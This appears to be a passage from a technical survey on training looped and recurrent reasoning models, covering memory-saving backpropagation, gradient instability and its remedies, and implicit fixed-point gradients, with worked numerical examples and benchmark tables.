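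Suppose a model takes 16 steps. The forward pass saves the states that enter steps 1, 5, 9 and 13, and keeps full activations only for the last four steps. The backward pass backpropagates through those four steps and frees their activations. It then reruns steps 9 to 12 from the saved state, keeping the activations, and backpropagates through them. It does the same for steps 5 to 8, then for steps 1 to 4. Peak memory is four steps of activations plus four saved states, instead of 16 steps of activations, but the method runs 12 extra forward steps.

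Other schedules use less memory. At one extreme, the software keeps only the starting state and reruns the model from the beginning for every backward step. Recursive halving, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes, stores the middle state and applies the same procedure to the second half, then to the first. In the table, a backward step counts as two forward steps, the usual estimate for a Transformer.

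| Schedule for 16 steps | Steps of activations held at once | Saved states | Forward steps run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 16 | none extra | 16 | 1 |
| Four blocks of four | 4 | 4 | 28 | 1.25 |
| Recursive halving | 1 | 5 | 48 | 1.67 |
| Restart from the beginning | 1 | 1 | 136 | 3.5 |

Splitting K steps into about √K blocks is a common compromise. Memory then grows with the square root of K, and *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* estimates the extra computation at about one forward pass, which adds at most a third to the total time. For 100 steps, peak memory holds 10 steps of activations and 10 saved states. If the memory limit is known, the Revolve algorithm finds the schedule with the least recomputation. *Backpropagation for long sequences* (2018) lists the conditions for this: a known number of layers, states of equal size, equal time per layer,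 and negligible time to save a state. An unrolled recurrent model meets the first three because every step applies the same network to a state of the same shape.

Checkpointing also made it possible to train the looped language model that had run out of memory at 30 repetitions. Recomputing layer by layer reduced the memory needed to 28 gibibytes (30 gigabytes). A training step took about 1.3 times as long as one that differentiated 10 repetitions without recomputing, but this ratio reflects both the recomputation and the different number of repetitions differentiated. Checkpointing would probably also have let TRM's two failed configurations fit on their GPU, with somewhat longer training time.

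### Reversible updates

A second way to avoid storage is to design the step so that the software can calculate its input from its output. *Depth Memory* (2026) traces this idea to reversible residual networks, which split the state into two halves, a and b, that update each other by addition:

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any networks, because reversing the step only requires running them again and subtracting:

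b = b′ − G(a′)

a = a′ − F(b)

For example, let F and G both halve their input, and start with a = 2 and b = 4. The step gives a′ = 4 and b′ = 6. Reversing the step gives b = 6 − 2 = 4 and a = 4 − 2 = 2. The backward pass can rebuild every state this way, starting from the last, so activation memory no longer grows with the number of steps. Evaluating F and G again at each step adds about a third to the training time.

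Developers of ordinary language models have recently adopted reversible layers. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model trained on a single machine with eight GPUs, using reversible layers to free memory for longer inputs and more layers. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how to convert an existing model into a reversible one by further training. The layers in these models do not share weights, but reversibility saves memory either way.

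Reversible steps are hard to use for recurrent reasoning because they can't discard information, while a model that settles at a fixed point takes many different states to the same one. In the running example with w = 0.5 and x = 1, the inverse is z = 2(z′ − 1), which doubles any rounding error at every step back. A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, so after about 24 steps back the error is as large as the state. Reversible recurrent networks, an earlier design for sequences, handle this by storing the information that each step discards. In the example this would be about one binary digit per number per step, which is far less than a full copy of the state but still grows with the number of steps. A model that settles can instead use the implicit gradient, which needs no stored steps.

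TRM's two arrays resemble the halves of a reversible network, but each update replaces an array with the network's output instead of adding to it, so the old array may not be recoverable from the new one.

### Carrying the gradient forwards

Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL) avoids storing steps by computing dz(t)/dw = D(t) + J(t) dz(t−1)/dw as the model runs, as in the first calculation on the running example. Potter and Rhodes (2026) combine RTRL with predictive coding in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* and credit RTRL to Williams and Zipser. They call dz(t)/dw the influence matrix, which has a row for each number in the state and a column for each weight. When a step has a loss, multiplying the derivative of that loss with respect to the state by the current influence matrix gives the gradient immediately.

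Memory no longer depends on the number of steps, but the influence matrix can be very large. A dense recurrent layer, in which every unit receives input from every other, has about n² weights for n units, so the matrix has about n³ entries and takes about n⁴ multiplications per step to update. With 512 units, that is 134 million entries and 69 billion multiplications per step for each example in the batch. One of TRM's arrays holds 81 × 512 = 41,472 numbers for a Sudoku, and the model has about 5 million weights, so the influence matrix for that array would occupy about 830 gigabytes for a single puzzle.

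RTRL needs much less memory and computation when the recurrence is element-wise, meaning each unit depends only on its own previous value and not on those of other units. Each weight then affects only its own unit, so almost all of the influence matrix is zero. Potter and Rhodes counted the storage for an element-wise model with 128 units that predicts the motion of a small drone from its propeller speeds. Over 200 steps, BPTT stores 180,000 values (703 kilobytes), while RTRL stores 3,456 values (13.5 kilobytes). At 10,000 steps, BPTT needs about 35 megabytes and RTRL still needs 13.5 kilobytes. The count covers only the recurrent part of the model and leaves out computing time. For a dense layer of the same width, RTRL would need an influence matrix of 2.1 million values, almost 12 times what BPTT stored for 200 steps.

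Element-wise recurrence suits models that read long sequences, where each unit can act as a separate memory. It works poorly for puzzles such as Sudoku, where a step is useful because it lets the state of one cell change the states of others, so each unit depends on many others. Stacking layers also takes more memory and computation, since exact RTRL needs L(L + 1)/2 influence matrices for L recurrent layers. Low-rank or sparse approximations make the influence matrix smaller, but the gradient is then no longer exact.

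## Why training through many steps becomes unstable

Checkpointing and reversible updates can fit a long chain of steps into memory, but they do not change the gradient, and the exact gradient of a long chain often works poorly for training. The error signal can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously as it passes back through the steps. The recurrent state can also drift as the model repeatedly applies the same weights, and a training run that has gone well for a long time can then collapse.

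### An early step's influence is a product of Jacobians

With a loss on the last step, step t's term in the gradient sum is

dL/dz(K) × J(K) J(K−1) … J(t+1) × D(t)

The product of the K − t Jacobians in the middle determines how much an early step contributes to the gradient. If the state is a single number and every Jacobian is 0.9, the error signal shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of its original size over fifty steps back. If every Jacobian is 1.1, it grows to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times its original size.

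Researchers call these outcomes vanishing and exploding gradients. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi gave the classic analysis in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), and a follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, attributes the difficulty to this product of matrices. When the early terms vanish, the last steps still contribute to the gradient, but the update doesn't correct errors from the early steps. When the early terms explode, they swamp the late steps' contributions.

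### Spectral radius and matrix norm

A Jacobian matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyzed how this affects gradients over many steps in a linear network, whose Jacobian is the same at every step. They split the error signal into components along the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only rescales. Going back n steps multiplies each component by the nth power of its eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, called the spectral radius, comes to dominate. If the spectral radius is below 1, every long-range term vanishes. Gradients can explode only if it is above 1 and the error signal has a component in a growing direction.

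The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which one multiplication can lengthen any vector. It can be much larger than the spectral radius. Take a state of two numbers with the update

a ← 0.5a + 4b

b ← 0.5b

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the norm is about 4.06. Raising b by 0.1 raises a by 0.4 after one step, 0.4 after two, 0.3 after three and 0.2 after four. After ten steps the effect on a is only 0.008. The spectral radius determines whether a disturbance dies out over many steps, while the norm limits how much a single step can amplify it. A norm below 1 guarantees that every disturbance shrinks at every step, which is more than stability requires. For this reason, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that penalizing the norm may reduce a model's expressive power too much.

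The spectral radius reliably predicts whether disturbances grow over many steps only when the Jacobian barely changes from step to step, as it does near a fixed point. Suppose the update above alternates with its mirror image, in which b receives 4a. Each matrix has a spectral radius of 0.5, but alternating them stretches some disturbances about 16.5-fold every two steps. If the Jacobian's norm is below 1 at every step, disturbances can't grow this way, even when the Jacobian keeps changing.

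Pascanu and colleagues use the norm to extend their result to nonlinear networks. Their recurrent step multiplies the state by a weight matrix and applies a function whose slope is at most 1 for tanh and ¼ for the sigmoid. They prove that long-range terms vanish if the norm of the weight matrix is below 1 for tanh or below 4 for the sigmoid. The largest eigenvalue can replace the norm in this proof only for special matrices, such as symmetric ones, where the two are equal.

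### Steep walls in the loss

An exploding gradient does damage because it appears suddenly. For example, if a model with no input starts from a state of 0.5 and multiplies it by w at each of 50 steps, the derivative of the last state with respect to w is 0.14 at w = 0.9, 25 at w = 1 and 2,668 at w = 1.1. The second derivative grows at a similar rate, so the slope changes very quickly. Pascanu and colleagues describe the resulting loss surface as a wide valley with a steep wall. Gradient descent can cross the valley floor smoothly for many updates, then hit the wall and take one huge step that erases what the model has learned.

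Walls can also arise in a nonlinear network with several fixed points. Each fixed point has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states that end up there. Near the border between two basins, a small change can send the state to a different fixed point, so the gradient is very large. Deep inside a basin, the same change has no lasting effect and the gradient vanishes. Bengio and colleagues showed in 1994 that if a network stores a bit by settling into one of several fixed points, either noise can easily knock it out of that state or its gradients shrink exponentially.

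Vanishing gradients are sometimes appropriate in a reasoning model. Once the state has settled on the correct Sudoku grid, it should no longer depend on the route it took. Vanishing gradients are harmful when an early step sends the state into the wrong basin of attraction. The final error is then large, but no small change to that early step would have altered it, so the gradient contains almost no information about the mistake.

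The same analysis explains why training can become unstable late. Pascanu and colleagues note that their networks start training with a spectral radius below 1. Learning to use information from further back requires a larger radius, so successful training pushes the network towards the range where gradients explode.

### Gradient spikes in recurrent reasoning models

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients in a language model built on the HRM design, keeping the forward computation fixed while varying how many steps the backward pass covered. Gradient sizes varied more as the backward pass grew longer, and full backpropagation produced rare spikes far larger than any in the truncated runs.

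Their proposed explanation is that the logarithm of a long random product behaves like a sum of random numbers. Suppose each step multiplies the error signal by either 0.8 or 1.25, with equal chance. The two factors cancel, so the typical product is 1 at any chain length. After 10 steps, the product is at most about 9.3. After 50 steps, about 3% of products are above 20 and about 3% are below 1/20. Longer chains therefore produce more extreme gradients even when the average step neither stretches nor shrinks the signal.

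The simplest response is to shorten the chain, and HRM-Text backpropagates through only two steps early in training and five later. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise leave the chain's early steps out of backpropagation because the gradients from those steps add noise and instability. Chain length isn't the only factor, however. Wang and colleagues also trained language versions of TRM. A version with 1 billion weights and only two inner updates per supervision block was unstable, while a version with 0.6 billion weights and six inner updates trained stably. They suspect that cutting the number of recursions weakened the iterative computation.

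### Drift of the state

A model can also fail in the forward pass. A recurrent model repeats the same error at every step, whereas errors in different layers of an ordinary deep network can partly cancel. The main model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues, for example, applies its network up to 192 times to each puzzle. If each application lengthened the state by 1%, the state would end up almost seven times its original length. Shakhvalieva and colleagues point out that the size of the state's updates and the pace of refinement can both drift this way when each step replaces the old state.

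Yang and colleagues studied drift in a small Transformer that repeats one block four times to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Transformers normalise their activations, which means rescaling each vector to a standard size. The researchers tested three kinds of normalisation in four positions each and found that the kind made almost no difference, while the position decided how the state behaved. With the normalisation inside the update (Pre-Norm), the rule is

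z ← z + f(Norm(z))

Nothing limits the sum, so the state can grow with every step until it lies far outside the range that the output layer handles. With the normalisation around the sum (Post-Norm), the rule is

z ← Norm(z + f(z))

The state stayed bounded but tended to settle at points that gave wrong answers. Adding layers before and after the loop changed neither pattern, and penalizing the difference between successive states barely helped.

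Drift and exploding gradients can both build up over a training run. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM soon overfits and then diverges when trained on small datasets. Milder declines occur even in models with many safeguards. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a model on Conway's Game of Life, where fixed rules determine whether each cell in a grid lives or dies based on its neighbours. Given a starting grid and a number k, the model must output the grid after exactly k rounds. In one run, its accuracy rose to 65.98% at epoch 1,150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell to 64.01% by epoch 2,000.

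### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient to a threshold c. If the gradient g is longer than c, the software replaces it with

g ← c × g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The direction stays the same. In the 50-step example above, suppose w = 1.1, the target for the last state is 0.7 and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is about 155,000. With a learning rate of 0.001, an unclipped update would move w from 1.1 to about −154. Clipping at 1 moves it to 1.099, from where training can continue.

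Pascanu and colleagues proposed this rule as a refinement of an earlier version by Mikolov, which clipped each entry of the gradient separately. Clipping lowered the test loss for predicting the next notes in a collection of folk tunes from 3.80 to 3.48, and the test loss on English text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The training loss also fell, so clipping helped optimisation rather than preventing overfitting.

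Clipping cannot restore an error signal that has vanished. In one test by Pascanu and colleagues, a network read a long stream of symbols and had to report the order of the two relevant ones. Plain gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without clipping. They then added a penalty that is zero when the error signal stays the same size from one step to the next. With both clipping and the penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. They warn that the penalty makes exploding gradients more likely, because it pushes the network towards the borders between basins of attraction, so it needs to be combined with clipping.

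Clipping matters less for recursive models because they are trained with variants of the Adam optimiser, which already divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient that is always 10 times too large therefore produces nearly the same updates. With these optimisers, clipping mainly protects against sudden spikes.

### Placing the normalisation

Post-Norm keeps the state bounded, but it can make the error signal fade. If each step adds an update that is as long as the state and at right angles to it, the sum is √2 times as long as the state. Normalising the sum then divides the error signal along the direct path from the old state to the new one by √2. Over 50 steps, the signal along this path shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size.

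HRM-Text uses a compromise called MagicNorm. The layers inside each recurrent module use Pre-Norm, which leaves a direct path for the gradient, and a single normalisation at the module's exit bounds the state. The forward pass applies this final normalisation at every step, but backpropagation covers at most the last five steps. The error signal therefore passes through it at most five times, and the fading in the example would stop at about 0.18.

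### Gated and bounded updates

A residual update adds a change to the old state instead of replacing it. A gated update also multiplies the change by a number α between 0 and 1:

z ← z + α(f(z) − z)

For a single-number state, the Jacobian becomes 1 − α + αJ, where J is the Jacobian of f. With α = 0.5, a Jacobian of 0.5 becomes 0.75 and one of 1.5 becomes 1.25. Gating thus moves the Jacobian closer to 1, which slows both fading and growth, although a Jacobian above 1 stays above 1. Gating can also turn a growing oscillation into convergence, because a Jacobian of −1.5 becomes −0.25. The fixed points don't move, because f(z) − z is zero there. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, uses the same idea. Its memory units keep their value through a self-connection fixed at 1, and learned gates control what enters and leaves.

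Shakhvalieva and colleagues combine a gate with a limit on the size of the change. Like HRM, their model has a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H. For the fast state, the shared network L first proposes a replacement, and the difference from the current state is the proposed change:

Δ = L(z_L + z_H + x) − z_L

r = ‖Δ‖ / (‖z_L‖ + ε)

Δ̂ = Δ / max(r/τ, 1)

α = σ(wᵀ(z_H + z_L + x) + b)

z_L ← Norm(z_L + αΔ̂)

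Here r is the length of the change relative to the state, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and τ = 0.7 is the largest relative change allowed. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and b are trainable. The model does this separately for every position, such as each cell of a grid, so some cells can change quickly while others stay almost still. If a cell's state has length 10 and the proposed change has length 14, then r = 1.4 and the bound halves the change to length 7. The gate starts near ½, so early in training the model would apply a change of length about 3.5. Backpropagation treats the scaling factor max(r/τ, 1) as a constant.

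### Penalising an unstable Jacobian

Yang and colleagues penalise the spectral radius directly by adding an estimate of it to the loss. The Jacobian is too large for its eigenvalues to be computed in practice, so they multiply a random vector by it, rescale the result to length 1, multiply by the Jacobian again, and penalise the squared length of the outcome. Repeating the last two multiplication steps many times would make the estimate converge to the true radius, but it would also complicate the gradients, so they rescale and multiply again only once. The resulting estimate can be far off. In the two-number example above, starting from a push on b gives 0.99 instead of 0.5. Yang and colleagues accept that single estimates may be noisy and rely on the average over many examples.

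They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, on 400,000 maths problems, using the penalty and a random number of loops in each batch. With four loops, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 74.18%, against 70.46% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.41% for the original model. Accuracy also fell less when the model ran for more loops than usual.

Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, add losses that push the state towards a stable equilibrium and a loss that keeps the internal states from collapsing into nearly identical ones. Their 5-million-weight model solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 87.4% for TRM. They also changed the update rule and the way they balance the losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stability losses.

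### One dropout mask for all steps

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, sets a random selection of activations to zero during training. It normally uses a new selection, or mask, for each layer, so every step of a recurrent model applies a slightly different function. The state then has no shared fixed point to approach, and the random disturbances accumulate.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues instead draw the masks once, when a puzzle enters training, and reuse them at every inference step and every supervision step until the model finishes that puzzle. The model therefore applies the same function throughout a puzzle, though the function still changes between puzzles. At the start of each supervision step, they also add random noise to the input and both states, scaled to 0.3% to 0.5% of each vector's length, to keep the model from depending on one exact path.

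### Averaging the weights

Many recursive models keep a second copy of the weights that follows the first slowly. TRM updates this copy after every training step by the rule

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

The weight average covers roughly the last thousand updates, so one bad update moves it very little. Developers test the averaged copy, while training continues with the ordinary weights. Averaging therefore protects the tested model from the fluctuations that the gradients cause, but it does not make the gradients smaller or steadier.

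Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that averaging the weights prevented sharp collapses and raised TRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme from 79.9% to 87.4%. In the Game of Life run described above, averaging made little difference. The averaged weights ended at 64.01% and the ordinary weights at 63.70%, and their best scores were almost identical.

### Adding the remedies one at a time

In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' table, each row keeps the remedies from the rows above it. All versions, including the base model, normalise the state after each cycle and use averaged weights. The out-of-distribution column combines starting grids absent from training with requests for 1, 2, 3 or 10 more rounds than the model had seen for a given grid. Each entry gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation over three random seeds.

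| Version | Game of Life, in distribution | Game of Life, out of distribution | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.95 ± 3.32 | 63.87 ± 2.90 | 97.29 ± 1.06 |
| + gate | 64.24 ± 2.59 | 65.89 ± 2.77 | 98.41 ± 0.25 |
| + gradient clipping | 62.41 ± 1.56 | 63.87 ± 1.54 | 98.50 ± 0.20 |
| + reused dropout mask | 61.82 ± 0.34 | 62.09 ± 0.41 | 98.36 ± 0.25 |
| + noise | 66.08 ± 0.11 | 65.80 ± 0.13 | 98.41 ± 0.21 |

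The remedies mostly made results more repeatable. On Game of Life, the spread between seeds fell from about 3 points to about 0.1. Clipping and the reused mask reduced the spread but lowered the average, and adding noise then raised the average by about 4 points. On Sudoku, the gate accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the later additions changed the score by no more than the variation between seeds.

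Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The order of the rows also matters, since noise might have less effect without the dropout mask. The bound on the size of the update has no row of its own, so its separate contribution is unknown.

### Splitting the batch

When a batch of puzzles does not fit in memory, developers often use gradient accumulation. They process the batch in smaller groups, add up the gradients, and update the weights once at the end. For an ordinary network this gives nearly the same update as processing the whole batch together.

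In their Game of Life experiments, Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the effective batch, the number of examples behind each weight update, at 8,192. When the hardware processed all 8,192 examples at once, out-of-distribution accuracy was 63.16%. When it processed them in four groups of 2,048, accuracy was 37.71%, and the mean length of the gradient before clipping rose from 0.38 to 65.46. Adding the four gradients without averaging them would explain only a fourfold increase, but the length increased about 170-fold.

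The experiment does not identify the cause, but it may involve the states that the model carries between supervision steps. If the software keeps the same 2,048 puzzles while it accumulates four gradients, each update uses four successive states of those puzzles instead of 8,192 different puzzles, and the weights stay fixed while the states change. The result comes from one task and one model, but it suggests that training runs with the same nominal batch size may not be comparable.

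## The gradient at a fixed point, without unrolling

Backpropagation through time differentiates the steps the model took. If the model runs until its state stops changing, we can compute the gradient another way, because the final state satisfies an equation that does not include those steps. In the running example, z ← 0.5z + 1, the state settles at 2 whether it starts from 0 or from 100.

Almeida and Pineda used this fact to train small recurrent networks in the 1980s. Bai, Kolter and Koltun applied it to language models with up to 180 million weights in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). They had observed that networks which apply the same layer repeatedly tend to approach a fixed point as they get deeper. Their deep equilibrium model (DEQ) finds the fixed point with a numerical solver, computes its output from that point, and differentiates the fixed-point equation to get the gradient.

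### Differentiating the equation

Call the fixed point z*, so that z* = f(z*, x). The state that enters f is now the same as the state that leaves it, so the step-by-step rule from the unrolled model, with D and J taken at the fixed point, has z* on both sides:

dz*/dw = D + J dz*/dw

Moving the last term to the left gives

(I − J) dz*/dw = D

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Solving for dz*/dw and multiplying by the derivative of the loss gives the implicit gradient:

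dL/dw = dL/dz* (I − J)⁻¹ D

In the running example, D is the fixed point itself, 2, and J is 0.5, so dz*/dw = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. The target is 3, so the derivative of the loss with respect to z* is 2 − 3 = −1 and the implicit gradient is −4. Differentiating the fixed point 1/(1 − w) directly also gives dz*/dw = 4 at w = 0.5.

Unrolling four steps gave −3.094. This gradient and the implicit one are both exact, but they are gradients of different losses. The unrolled gradient improves the fourth state, 1.875, while the implicit gradient improves the state at which the model would eventually settle. Training to convergence on the fourth state gave w ≈ 0.81 and a fixed point above 5. Training on the fixed point gives w = 2/3. With that weight, the fourth state is only 2.41, but later states approach 3.

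### Why memory stays constant

A real network's Jacobian is too large to write out, let alone invert. The backward pass instead looks for the row of numbers u that satisfies

u = uJ + dL/dz*

and then multiplies u by D. This is another fixed-point equation, and the software can solve it by repetition. In the example, u ← 0.5u − 1 starts at 0 and goes through −1, −1.5, −1.75 and −1.875 towards −2, and −2 × 2 = −4.

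Each of these backward iterations multiplies by the same Jacobian, evaluated at z*, so the software stores the activations of only one application of f, however many steps the forward solver took. Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer network that repeated one layer with a DEQ built from the same layer. The DEQ used 3.3 gigabytes of memory in training, while the 70-layer network used 24.7, or 5.2 with checkpointing. The DEQ's perplexity was 29.0, compared with 29.2 for the 70-layer network, but it took 2.4 times as long to train.

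The forward pass doesn't have to just apply f repeatedly either. In the running example, the state changes by 0.5 and then 0.25, so a solver that extrapolates this halving can jump from 1.75 straight to 2. Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration, the usual solvers for DEQs, also extrapolate from recent states. Storing those states takes some extra memory during training and use.

The equation for u links every number in the state to every other. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) note in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that a network cannot solve it with purely local computations, so predictive coding models use equilibrium propagation to approximate the same gradient.

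### The one-step gradient is the first term of a series

If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals an infinite sum, called the Neumann series:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

In the example, dz*/dw = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4. Multiplying by the loss derivative of −1 gives −2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − …, which sums to −4.

The first term, −2, is the one-step gradient. To compute it, the software runs the model to its fixed point, detaches the state, applies f once more and backpropagates through that application alone. The second term, −1, is the contribution of the step before, and each later term comes from one step further back. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Training Implicit Models* that unrolling would give the whole series if the model started at the fixed point and took infinitely many steps there. Truncated BPTT on a settled state therefore keeps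 the first few terms, one for each step within the gradient horizon.

How much that leaves out depends on J. For a state of one number, k terms recover a fraction 1 − Jᵏ of the gradient:

| J | 1 term | 5 terms | 20 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

When the state is a single number, the terms missing from the one-step gradient affect only its length, which a larger learning rate can make up for. When the state has many numbers, the missing terms also affect the gradient's direction. For example, if one part of the state has J = 0.5 and an independent part has J = 0.99, the exact gradient multiplies their one-step contributions by 2 and by 100. The one-step gradient gives both the same weight, so it underweights the part that settles more slowly.

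### When the formula holds

The implicit gradient requires that a fixed point exists, that the solver reaches it, and that I − J is invertible. Setting w = 1 in the running example violates all three conditions, because the state grows by 1 at every step and 1 − J is 0.

With w = 2 there is a fixed point at −1, since 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, but plain iteration from 0 moves away from it through 1, 3 and 7. Newton's method would find it in one step, and the implicit formula correctly gives dz*/dw = 1. The series 1 + 2 + 4 + … grows without limit, and keeping only its first term gives a gradient of −1, which has the wrong sign. A good solver can therefore find fixed points that iteration would never reach, and the implicit formula can differentiate them, but truncating the series is no longer justified there.

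None of these problems arise if the update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor L below 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, give the standard theorem that if f is a contraction within some region and never leads out of it, the region contains exactly one fixed point, each step multiplies the distance to that point by at most L, and I − J is invertible. They caution that a trained Transformer block may not be a contraction.

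A working model can be far from meeting the contraction condition, as measurements on TRM show. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* examined the Jacobian at 750 states that a trained TRM visited while working on hard Sudokus. At every state, some small disturbance would have grown in the next step. The largest possible growth was typically about 27-fold, even for puzzles the model had solved. Yet the solved states barely moved, and a disturbance along their direction of motion shrank to about 0.3 of its size or less. Convergence near a solution is possible here because one-step growth does not imply long-run growth, but the contraction theorem does not guarantee it when distance is measured in the ordinary way.

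### Stopping early, and slower solvers

A solver stops when a step changes the state by less than some tolerance, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. Inside a contracting region, *Equilibrium Reasoners* bounds the remaining distance to the fixed point by that change divided by 1 − L. At 1.875 in the running example, one more step changes the state by 0.0625, and 0.0625 / 0.5 = 0.125 is exactly the distance to the fixed point at 2. If L were 0.99, the same change would allow a distance of up to 6.25.

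An implicit gradient computed before the state converges can have the wrong sign. Suppose w = 0.95, x = 1 and the target is 18. After 30 steps from 0, the state is 15.7, below the target, so the formula raises w. But the fixed point is 20, above the target, so the correct update lowers w.

Training tends to make the solver more likely to stop before it reaches the fixed point. Bai and colleagues saw the number of solver iterations rise gradually over training, and suggested that training enlarges the Jacobian. The running example shows why it might, since larger fixed points require larger values of w. A fixed point of 3 requires w = 0.667, one of 10 requires 0.9, and one of 100 requires 0.99. Plain iteration is slower at larger w. Cutting the distance to the fixed point a thousandfold takes 10 steps at w = 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99.

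In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that a DEQ may need more than three times as many iterations at the end of training as at the start. Their language model generalised worse when they allowed fewer than 30 evaluations of f per solve, and often diverged with fewer than 20.

Bai and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, which they estimate by multiplying J by one random vector. The square root of that sum is never smaller than the spectral radius, so keeping it low also limits the radius. The language model then needed 12 to 14 evaluations instead of 30, and its training time fell from 3.1 to about 1.5 times that of an ordinary Transformer. Perplexity worsened slightly, from 24.0 to between 24.5 and 24.9. They acknowledge that the penalty eases the growing instability without removing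 its cause, and that too strong a penalty hurts accuracy.

### Cheaper backward passes

Solving for u accurately takes a lot of computation. Geng and colleagues note that earlier DEQs used over 30 solver iterations in the backward pass alone, and that one image model took weeks to train on eight GPUs. The result is still inexact, since *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes even the full implicit gradient as a numerical approximation.

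Jacobian-free backpropagation drops the inverse and uses the one-step gradient. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) prove in *JFB* that a small update in this direction lowers the loss if f is a contraction and its output responds almost equally to weight changes in every direction. The second condition is strict. When f contracts by a factor of 0.9, the strongest response can be only about 5% larger than the weakest. Wu Fung and colleagues did not enforce this condition, found that training worked anyway, and suggest that the worst case rarely occurs.

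Geng and colleagues' phantom gradients lie between one step and the full solve. They keep k terms of the series and can damp the update, like a gated update with a fixed gate λ. In the running example, three undamped terms give −3.5 and three terms with λ = 0.5 give −2.31, so damping makes the result less accurate here. Damping helps when J is −1.5, for example, where the plain series diverges but the damped one converges to the correct inverse, 0.4. On the ImageNet image collection, phantom gradients made the backward pass 12 times as fast and training as a whole 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, with accuracy similar to or better than the exact gradient's.

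### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models are the main recent attempt to train reasoning this way. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards. In the language version, an ordinary Transformer proposes an output for each token, and a separate block of one or two layers refines the proposal with Anderson acceleration until it settles. The block receives the original proposal at every step. Without that input, only 12.4% of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 99.7% when the block received it.

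They compared three backward passes on a 60-million-weight model:

| Backward pass | Perplexity | Relative memory | Relative time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative solve for u | 33.91 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Phantom gradient, three steps | 34.02 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One-step gradient | 34.05 | 1 | 1 |

The exact solve barely justified its extra computation. This may not carry over to other models, because the proposing Transformer learned to start very near the fixed point, so the solver had little to do. The models with 140 and 370 million weights used the one-step gradient, but the listed settings for the largest, with 770 million, include an iterative backward solve. That model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for a plain Transformer of its size and 12.49 for Parcae, a looped model trained by unrolling. Across the three sizes, training took 25 to 31% fewer operations than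 Parcae's.

For puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad kept TRM's two arrays and supervision steps but replaced the fixed number of updates with a solver that starts from the final state of the previous supervision step. They used phantom gradients here, arguing that the one-step gradient can be too crude with only a thousand examples. The dispute over HRM also involves this issue.

| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
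|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

At 7 million weights, where TRM trains properly, unrolling beat the fixed-point method by a wide margin. The Attractor Model did better than TRM only at a size where TRM failed completely. The Attractor Model's 91.4% is not far above the 87.4% of Jolicoeur-Martineau's much smaller TRM, and well below the best recursive model's score.

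Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad attribute the better scaling to a regularising effect of fixed-point training. They argue that (I − J)⁻¹ becomes very large as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, so the gradient forms a barrier that keeps the model stable. This argument assumes that the weights move continuously, but real updates are discrete steps. In the running example with w = 0.9 and a target of 12, the gradient is −200, so a learning rate of 0.001 moves w to 1.1, past the barrier. The one-step gradient contains no inverse, so it has no such barrier.

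### Equilibrium Reasoners

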